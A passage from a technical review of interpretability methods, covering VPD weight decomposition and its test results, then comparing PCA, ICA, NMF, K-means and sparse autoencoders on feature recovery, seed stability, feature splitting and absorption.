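Measuring these values directly would require testing an impossible number of combinations, so a second neural network is trained to predict them. It takes as input the activation vectors going into every decomposed matrix, at every position in the text. For the language model described below, this second network was an eight-layer transformer. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model has.

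The predictions determine how much of each subcomponent the method may remove. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is also 1, whatever the value of $r_c$. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if $g_c$ is 0.6, it can take any value from 0.6 to 1. The model then runs with its original matrices replaced by the masked ones:

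$$W' = m_\Delta\,\Delta + \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top$$

The model's predictions should stay the same for every permitted choice of masks. This is much stricter than requiring the model to work when all the unneeded subcomponents are removed. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important.

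The method can't try every choice of masks, so it samples them in two ways. The first, which SPD also uses, is to draw the $r_c$ at random. This tests average cases but can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could still find combinations that made the predictions worse than random ones. VPD therefore also uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the $r_c$ to make the predictions as bad as possible.

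Because of superposition, an adversary with complete freedom would reject some good decompositions. Suppose a layer contains 400 circuits that are inactive on the current input, and each adds interference of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ to some output. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.2$. But an adversary could remove the circuits with a negative contribution and keep the other 200 or so, for a total of 2. The inactive circuits would then seem important, even though the network isn't using them. To prevent this, the evaluation makes the adversary use the same $r_c$ for a whole batch of text. During training, the adversary's choices carry over from one batch to the next, so it can't easily tune them to particular sentences.

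#### The five losses

Training combines five losses. Two of them measure how far the predictions change under random and adversarial masks. A third keeps the leftover matrix small. The fourth penalises high importance values, summed over the subcomponents and averaged over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c g_c^{\,p}\Big]$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Starting high makes the early stages easier, and lowering $p$ brings the penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

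The last loss deals with subcomponents that combine two unrelated jobs. Even a rank-one matrix can do this. The researchers found some that did one thing when the incoming vector pointed strongly along $V_c$ and another when it pointed the opposite way. The fourth loss doesn't discourage such combinations. If a subcomponent is needed on 1,000 tokens, and splitting it would give two subcomponents needed on 500 tokens each, the total is 1,000 either way. The fifth loss therefore multiplies each subcomponent's total importance in a batch, $s_c$, by a logarithm:

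$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} \propto \sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

In the example, splitting the subcomponent lowers this sum from about 9,970 to 8,970. One of VPD's losses therefore favors having more, narrower subcomponents, which makes the method slightly less neutral than it first appears. The losses from the masks have to counteract this. The researchers chose the formula partly by trial and error, and they say nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

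### Why narrow pieces fail the test

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* argued that parameter decomposition should avoid feature splitting because the pieces must add up to the original weights, but this condition isn't enough by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could invent a separate piece for each training input that reproduces the right output for that input alone. One more piece, marked as never needed, could make the total equal the original weights, but the resulting lookup table would explain nothing about the network.

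A small example shows why the masks rule this out. Suppose part of a network passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged, and the vectors in the data point in only four directions, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Two perpendicular pieces describe this step correctly, but the diagonal vectors need both. A sparser alternative has four pieces, $v_i v_i^\top$, one for each direction $v_i$, and marks only the matching piece as needed. These pieces add up to twice the identity matrix, so a leftover of minus the identity corrects the total.

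With every unneeded piece removed, the alternative correctly maps the vector $(1,0)$ to itself. But the masks can also leave unneeded pieces in place. If the 45-degree piece stays, it adds $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the output becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$. The two perpendicular pieces don't have this problem, because the unneeded one adds nothing to the output for $(1,0)$, whatever its mask.

The same test helps with the earlier example of coloured shapes, where a sparse autoencoder (SAE) prefers one latent for each combination. Each activation vector there is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, so

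$$a_{\text{red square}} + a_{\text{blue circle}} = a_{\text{red circle}} + a_{\text{blue square}}$$

Suppose a subcomponent's weighted sum is 1 for red squares and 0 for red circles and blue squares. By the equation, it must then be $-1$ for blue circles. A subcomponent meant only for red squares would disturb the output for blue circles whenever its mask left it in place. Subcomponents that read colour and shape separately avoid this problem if later layers also use colour and shape separately.

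If a decomposition passes the strict test, researchers should also be able to combine its explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's output on one sentence, and another set accounts for its output on a second, the two sets together should still work for both. Researchers could then build an account of the whole model from explanations of single examples. How far this works depends on how well a real decomposition passes the test.

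### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tried VPD on a four-layer transformer that they had trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices that contain these 28 million parameters. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model's training had used.

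Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were in use at the end of training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were needed at each position in the text. The first layer had 3,709 subcomponents in use, while the second had only 848.

VPD could have used more subcomponents than an ordinary factorisation, but overall it didn't. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so singular value decomposition could return up to 18,432 pieces, almost twice the number VPD uses. Some matrices in the first and last layers may still use more than 768 subcomponents each. The low total is only weak evidence against superposition, for two reasons. Several matrices read from the same residual stream, and together they could read along more than 768 directions. VPD also leaves out anything the model can lose with little effect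 on its performance.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place and the leftover matrices removed. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
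| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

All the subcomponents together almost reproduce the original model. Keeping only the needed ones raises the loss by 0.23, so the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability on average. This is a good result with only 2 percent of the subcomponents in use. But the original model had reached that loss after only 12 percent of its training, so the needed subcomponents may miss much of what it learned later. The random masks raise the loss less, probably because they leave about half of each unneeded subcomponent in place on average. If those subcomponents were truly unneeded, the amount left in place wouldn't affect the loss.

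The researchers found one published figure to compare with the last column. Inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into a single layer of GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to the level it had reached after 10 percent of its training. VPD's 8 to 27 percent covers all four layers at once, but the comparison assumes that the two models were trained with similar efficiency, and they differ greatly in size.

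#### Under attack

The adversarial test gave much worse results. It measures the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero if they agree completely. The adversary raised the divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. In the usual definition of the measure, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some ways of removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents make the model's predictions far worse than giving every token equal probability.

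Some of this may be the harmless interference that an adversary can always exploit. But the adversary had to use the same masks on 128 passages of 512 tokens each, which should have made it hard to exploit the noise in any one passage. The researchers say the decomposition is clearly not robust at 160 steps, and they think much better results are possible. They don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone would actually want to make, such as erasing a model's knowledge of biology, and whether the decomposition is robust to them. That test is sensible for editing, but it is less reassuring for the plan to combine explanations of single sentences into an account of the whole model, since that plan depends on unneeded subcomponents staying harmless in many different combinations.

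#### More capacity, but not more pieces

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 9,972 because they counted only subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens.) Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. By contrast, when they enlarged transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, nearly all the new latents were used.

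They also looked for subcomponents that had split between a small decomposition and a large one. They counted two units as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of subcomponents for VPD. This second result is less convincing than the first, because VPD's subcomponents differ a lot from one run to the next, so few of them would have several matches in any case.

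The researchers measured these differences by running the main decomposition from five random starting points. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar subcomponent in another and averaged the similarities. The average was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. When trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, they scored only 0.44 and 0.35.

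Some disagreement is expected, because many different sets of subcomponents can add up to the same mechanism when they are always needed together, as with the identity matrix. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should remove this ambiguity, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers didn't tune the grouping carefully, so better groups might agree more closely. They also suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions rather than one correct one. In that case, VPD could find a consistent number of mechanisms in a network without finding the same mechanisms each time.

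### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the closest alternative to VPD because they are also meant to describe what a layer computes. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of the model with sparse versions and measured how much the prediction loss rose. There is no obvious way to match the number of VPD's subcomponents to the number of transcoder latents, so they compared the methods by active units per module, active units per MLP layer and active parameters. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity on all three measures.

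But the comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had trained to reproduce each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. They also varied the input to each transcoder, using either the original model's activations or the slightly wrong activations produced by the transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD when all four layers were replaced.

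| Method and training input | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders, altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders match or beat VPD when tested on the kind of input they were trained on, so VPD loses its overall advantage here, but they do very badly on the other kind. A transcoder that faithfully copied its layer should work in either test, so these transcoders have apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's masked matrices still belong to the original architecture, and its results hardly change between the tests.

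This is good evidence, but not proof, that VPD stays closer to the model's own computation. VPD's training masks random selections of the matrices and leaves the others unchanged, so it covers many mixtures of original and altered activations. The transcoders were trained on only one kind, and training them on both might make them less fragile. Per-layer transcoders trained one at a time did come closer to VPD, with a rise of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together.

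VPD's subcomponents scored about as well on interpretability as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. In the test, a language model had to pick out the one passage that did not activate a unit from several that did. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The subcomponents scored this well only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, which made a large difference to the scores. That cut-off seems fair, because it raises the prediction loss by only 0.01. But the test has the same weakness as the scores for SAE latents, which Heap and colleagues found to be similar for trained and random networks.

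### Computations spread over attention heads

Transcoders usually replace MLP layers, and researchers have had trouble adapting them to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which gives every earlier token a score and takes more information from tokens with higher scores. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but a computation may involve several. VPD splits attention's weight matrices the same way it splits any others, and its subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer.

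A head computes its scores from two matrices, the query matrix for the current token and the key matrix for the earlier one. If both are sums of subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c\cdot x)\,\left(U_{c}^{h\,\top} R_\tau\, U_{c'}^{h}\right)(V_{c'}\cdot y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the activation vectors of the current and earlier tokens. $U_c^h$ and $U_{c'}^h$ are the parts of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that belong to head $h$, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. The second layer of the model had 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, giving 720 pairs. Many of the subcomponents had recognisable roles. For example, one key subcomponent responds to the word "it", and one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs.

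Bushnaq and colleagues used these pairs to study how the model attends to the previous token. By the usual standard, one head in the second layer does this. They found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent whose interaction, in several heads, is strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Both subcomponents have their largest weights in that second-layer head but substantial weights in others. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had very little effect. In the example prompts, removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

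The spread of the weights is weak evidence that the heads share this computation, as the researchers say, because a subcomponent covers all the heads by default. The removals are much stronger evidence. One of the two subcomponents is needed on 97 percent of tokens and the other on nearly 100 percent, which shows that VPD can find mechanisms that are almost always in use, even though it assumes that most of a network is idle most of the time.

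### From a list of pieces to an explanation

If the subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that was important for predicting emoticons. They edited its output direction by hand to make the model predict the letter "o" there. The edit worked as a proof of concept, but LoRA, a standard way of training a small change to a model's weights, performed better. They also chose this example because the model seemed to have only a few subcomponents for emoticons. Hand edits might be more useful when there are too few labelled examples to train on, or when someone needs to know what an edit does.

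Tracing a whole computation is harder. The researchers drew diagrams of how strongly the subcomponents influence one another on a given input, but the diagrams can't be used to calculate the model's output because they leave out how a neuron's nonlinear function combines the subcomponents that feed into it. The gradients behind the diagrams can also underestimate some influences, which was one reason for abandoning gradients after APD. Early checks suggest that the combinations at neurons may be simpler than they could have been, but the researchers consider this far from conclusive.

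The other obstacle is size. A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, yet decomposing it required a second network several times larger. Applying VPD to a new model also usually means retuning several settings. One of the most sensitive is the strength of the importance penalty, since too strong a penalty ruins the reconstruction and too weak a penalty leaves too many subcomponents active. Larger models will probably need a larger network to predict importance, and deeper ones may need a stronger adversary. The researchers suggest decomposing a model on only one kind of text, which would take less compute but recover only the subcomponents that matter for that text.

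## What each method recovers from the same activations

Splitting the weights takes much more computing power than working from activation vectors alone. Applying all the activation-based methods to the same small set of vectors, with features known in advance, can show how much they recover.

### Three features in a plane

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart:

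$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose that exactly one feature is present on each input, always with strength 1, and that all three are equally common. The activation vectors then form three points, with an average of zero and the covariance matrix

$$\frac13\left(f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top + f_3 f_3^\top\right) = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

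Principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs these points perfectly with two components. But the variance is ½ along every direction in the plane, so the pair of perpendicular axes it returns is arbitrary, and at most one of them can line up with a feature.

Classical independent component analysis (ICA) can also return only two directions here. A common version looks for directions in which the data has unusually high or low kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from extreme values. The kurtosis of these three points is 1.5 in every direction, so this version has no basis for choosing one direction over another either.

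K-means does much better, because with three centres it can put one on each point and recover all three features. Neighbour distance minimisation would keep the plane as a single block, because the two coordinates depend on each other whichever axes are used. That block reasonably describes one variable with three values, but it doesn't identify the values.

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) needs three factors because it can't subtract a factor. Two factors can only reach vectors that lie between them, and the three points surround the origin. The three features reconstruct every point perfectly, but so do many other triples. For example, the opposites of the features also work, since $f_1 = (-f_2) + (-f_3)$ and the same holds for the other two. Any three directions will do if they leave no gap of 180 degrees or more. The researcher could rule out the other triples by requiring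 every factor to match one of the data points, as separability does for ordinary NMF.

A sparse code adds a cost for using the directions. Suppose a researcher looks for three directions of length 1 that reconstruct every point with the smallest total strength. The true directions need a total of 1 per point. No other triple does as well, because a vector of length 1 always takes a total strength of at least 1, and takes exactly 1 only if one of the directions points straight at it. If all three directions turn by an angle $\theta$ of up to 60 degrees, the total per point becomes

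$$2\cos(60^\circ - \theta)$$

which is 1.73 at 30 degrees and 2 at 60 degrees, where the directions are the opposites of the features. The sparsity penalty therefore settles the choice that semi-NMF leaves open.

### Adding pairs

This success depends on the features never occurring together. The three directions add to zero, so $f_1 + f_2 = -f_3$, and an input with two features lands directly opposite the third. If pairs can also occur, there are six points, evenly spaced around a circle. Suppose all six are equally common.

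The covariance matrix is still half the identity, so nothing changes for PCA. K-means now needs six centres to reconstruct the data perfectly. A sparse code with six directions, one for each point, has an average total strength of 1. A code using the three true features has an average of 1.5, because the total is 1 for single features and 2 for pairs. K-means and sparse coding therefore both give six units, although only three features generated the data. A researcher might take this agreement as strong confirmation, because the two methods rest on different reasoning.

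Limiting the sparse code to three directions doesn't solve the problem. The opposites of the features need a total of 1 for pairs and 2 for single features, so they also average 1.5. More generally, if a share $p$ of the inputs are pairs, the true features average $1 + p$ and their opposites average $2 - p$, so the true features have the lower average only if fewer than half of the inputs are pairs.

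Another reason for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to end up with six units is that a ReLU encoder can't compute a single latent for $f_1$ that is correct on all six inputs. That latent should be 1 when the feature occurs alone or in either of its two pairs, and 0 on the other three inputs. The weighted sum plus bias would therefore have to equal 1 at three points that don't lie on a line, which would make it 1 everywhere, including on the inputs where the latent should be 0. A ReLU encoder can, however, compute six latents that are each active on one input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 f_1 \cdot a - 1)$ is 1 when the first feature occurs alone and 0 at the other five points.

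Which description is right depends on the rest of the network. Later neurons could read the three features separately, since $f_1 \cdot a$ is at least ½ whenever the first feature is present and at most −½ otherwise. They could also respond to each of the six points as a separate state, or use the points as positions on a six-hour clock, much as language models arrange the weekdays in a circle. The activations would be identical in all three cases, so, as with the red squares, a researcher would have to look at the later weights or gradients to tell them apart.

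### When a method has only one answer

PCA gives a unique set of directions, apart from their signs, when the variances along them are all different. If two variances are nearly equal, a slightly different sample of text can rotate those two directions a lot. Even a unique answer can be wrong, because PCA's directions are always perpendicular and so can't all match features that aren't.

Classical ICA recovers the true sources, up to the order, sign and scale of their directions, if the sources are independent, at most one of them is normally distributed, and there are no more sources than dimensions. This guarantee is stronger than PCA's, but it doesn't apply to the three features in the plane, because they outnumber the dimensions and exclude one another, so they aren't independent.

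Sparse coding is simpler to analyze when the researcher already knows the directions. If a vector had two different codes, each with at most $s$ active features, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2s$ directions that adds up to zero. So if no $2s$ directions can cancel in this way, every vector has at most one such code. No two of the three directions in the plane cancel, so codes with one active feature are unique. But all three together do cancel, so the guarantee fails for two active features.

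Nobody could check every set of $2s$ directions in a large dictionary. A classical result gives a sufficient condition that is easier to test:

$$s < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest overlap (the size of the dot product) between any two directions. With 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.0315, so this result covers at most 16 active features. It allows for the worst possible combination of features, and compressed sensing gives guarantees that cover more active features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that exact recovery is possible if the features are sparse enough and the layer approximately preserves the distances between sparse vectors. Random directions meet the second requirement with high probability at the layer width mentioned earlier, proportional to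 $s\log(k/s)$.

An SAE also has to learn the directions. Some theorems guarantee unique directions, but they also require data with enough different combinations of features. These theorems describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. In simulations by Liu, Issa and their co-authors, SAEs trained to output the true features did so accurately when the layer had enough neurons, but SAEs trained only on the activations recovered the features partially.

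Other simulations have gone better. Hänni and colleagues describe one in which Sharkey and others generated vectors from known sparse features and trained an SAE on them. Its latents matched the features closely, but only when the number of latents and the strength of the penalty were chosen well. In a real model, a researcher has to choose both without knowing the features.

### Different random seeds

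If there were one best set of latents and training reliably found it, an SAE's random starting weights wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two SAEs with different starting weights on the same data in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on activations from an MLP layer of Pythia 160M.

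To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

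Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents were less interpretable on average, but many had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. A single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima.

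Other studies have reported more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training runs robust to the random seed, though it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90 percent of latents shared, using smaller SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on total activation strength. In their own tests, such SAEs were also more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and others found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention a suggested explanation, that the studies had different proportions of latents that never activate, but leave the disagreement open.

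#### Which latents come back

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, compared 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar latent. On average, about 75 percent of them did. About 52 percent of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, while 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. These results are more hopeful than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the matching rule is more lenient. It required only a similar decoder direction and allowed several latents to share a partner.

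The unstable latents also contributed less to reconstruction. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for this difference, but removing the unstable latents still worsened the reconstructions far less. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, which more often tracked phrases or broader meanings. With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

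Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which interpretability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. This is some evidence against one of Heap and colleagues' explanations for their results, that random networks preserve sparse structure already present in the text. If SAEs were finding that structure, they should have found much the same directions each time they were trained.

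More stable SAEs can explain less variance. At a similar sparsity, SAEs with a ReLU encoder had 81 percent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs. This trade-off may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

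Unstable latents may reflect real structure that an SAE can divide up in several ways. The researchers demonstrated this with artificial 32-dimensional data in which each vector was the sum of eight features. Of the 100 features, 80 had directions spread through the whole space and 20 had directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs agreed much better on the plane itself.

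In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents occupied a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and the subspace from one run fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. But this subspace had about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of the layer's 768, far more than a plane's two, so some agreement between runs is unsurprising. The researchers say the artificial example shows a possible cause of unstable latents but doesn't prove that this cause explains all of them.

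#### Are the older methods more stable?

Some direct evidence suggests that matrix factorisation is more stable than SAEs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with semi-NMF and convex NMF on four image models. The SAEs had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but the NMF methods gave more consistent results across four runs with different seeds. For TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

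Fel and colleagues designed archetypal SAEs to combine the advantages of the older methods and ordinary SAEs. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or in practice of K-means centres, though one version allows a small deviation. They reported that archetypal SAEs were nearly as stable as the older methods and reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did.

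Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability came from the starting point. The archetypal SAEs in those experiments all began with the same K-means centres as their decoder directions, so they agreed perfectly before training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on Pythia 160M with random starts. The constraint slowed convergence, and after 50 million tokens the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two archetypal SAEs was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

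They also found that when a layer's average activation vector is far from zero, all the K-means centres look similar simply because they point partly towards it. In Pythia, the average similarity between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after subtracting the average vector. The public code for archetypal SAEs did not make this correction. The same effect could have raised the stability scores of convex NMF, whose directions are also averages of activation vectors, so the comparison with older methods needs repeating.

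Exact PCA gives the same directions every time, regardless of the random seed. There seems to be no comparable seed test for mixtures of factor analysers, but their results probably depend on the seed at least somewhat, since their training also starts partly from random values.

### Different sizes

What an SAE recovers also depends on the size the researcher chooses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs approach a complete list of indivisible features as they get larger. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

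One way to compare SAEs of different sizes is to move latents from the larger one into the smaller one. If a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstructions, it has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes them worse, the smaller SAE already had a latent for the same information, which is now counted twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions. When the two smallest SAEs were compared, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents fell below this threshold. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", which the smallest SAE's 768 latents had missed altogether.

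The remaining latents mostly represented information that the smaller SAE already captured, but with fewer active latents per token. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, as in ordinary feature splitting. Others resembled several of its latents, which suggests that they represented combinations.

To check this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, where chance is 20 percent. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same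 size.

The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain more than the parts the meta-SAE found. Dividing latents further also doesn't show which parts the network uses. If we applied the same procedure to the six directions from the example with pairs, three meta-latents could be either the original features or their opposites, and both solutions would be equally sparse.

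Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. This may not apply to every kind of decomposition, since VPD didn't use more pieces when more were available.

### Absorption and nested autoencoders

Enlarging an SAE can also damage the broad latents that remain. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because that name now had its own latent.

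This is called feature absorption. Unlike in feature splitting, the broad latent remains, but it has exceptions that aren't in its description. Someone who used the latent to detect references to girls would miss every occurrence of the name "Lily".

This happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty, which is also why one latent can stand for two features that often occur together. Lily always counts as female, so a Lily latent that points halfway between the "female" and "Lily" directions can rebuild the vector alone, and the female latent can stay inactive. In this case, lowering the penalty doesn't even require a spare latent.

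*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both problems using the first letters of words. To detect splitting, it trained classifiers on the best single latent for a letter, then the best two, and so on. If a second latent makes the classifier much more accurate, the letter is probably divided between latents. In one of the SAEs, this happened for "L" but not for "N". Sparser SAEs had more splitting and more absorption, and SAEs with more latents also had more absorption.

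Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are a proposed remedy. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few thousand have to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves. A larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert a - b^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(a)\, w_i^{\text{dec}} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

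where $m$ runs over the sizes of the groups. (Training also includes a small term that keeps latents from going unused.) If the smallest group has a latent for female words but none for Lily, the female latent has to respond to "Lily", because otherwise that group's reconstruction would suffer.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested groups. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Its latents also overlapped less, which suggests fewer of them stood for combinations. But its reconstructions explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer.

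These are large improvements for a small tradeoff, at least on first letters. Bussmann and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption come from the usual loss function, not from basic limits of SAEs. But the nested groups work by adding the assumption that broad features should come before narrow ones. The researcher still chooses the group sizes, and a broad and a narrow latent in the same group can still interfere with each other. The nested groups also don't show which latents the network uses. In the example with six points, a first group of three latents could still be the opposites of the features.

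### Recoverable structure

The table compares what the methods can recover when their assumptions hold. All but the last two rows describe methods that use only activation vectors.

| Method | Can recover | Cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The subspace with the most variance; perpendicular features with different variances | Features at other angles; more features than dimensions |
| Classical ICA | Independent features at any angle | Features that depend on one another; more features than dimensions |
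| NMF and semi-NMF | Features that only add, if each sometimes occurs alone and the researcher uses this fact | A unique set of features without such a condition |
| K-means | Separate groups of vectors, including different strengths along one direction | Which groups share a feature |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Regions, each with a small subspace of variation | Individual directions within a region; features shared between regions |
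| Neighbour distance minimisation | Fairly independent variables in perpendicular subspaces | Individual features within a subspace; variables whose subspaces overlap |
| Sparse autoencoder | More features than dimensions, if few are present at once | Separate features that often occur together, if a combined latent is sparser; the middle of three strengths along one direction |
| Local Interaction Basis | Directions that affect the next layer | More features than dimensions |
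| VPD | Weights that the network needs together, with or without superposition | Mechanisms that the network can lose with little effect on its output |

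## How the methods compare in detecting and steering concepts

Activations from a real language model may not satisfy any of these assumptions, and nobody has a list of the model's true features to check the results against. Researchers can instead test each method on the same practical tasks. The two most common are detecting whether a text contains a concept and steering the model to write about it.

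Many comparisons come from researchers introducing their own method, including the results for semi-NMF, mixtures of factor analysers and VPD. Another example is from 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues' SAE latents scored higher than principal components and ICA directions on automated interpretability. The comparison was fair in that all three methods were unsupervised, but later results from random networks made such scores less convincing. In early 2025, researchers with no new unsupervised method to promote tested SAEs on practical tasks in three studies and got much less favourable results.

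### AxBench

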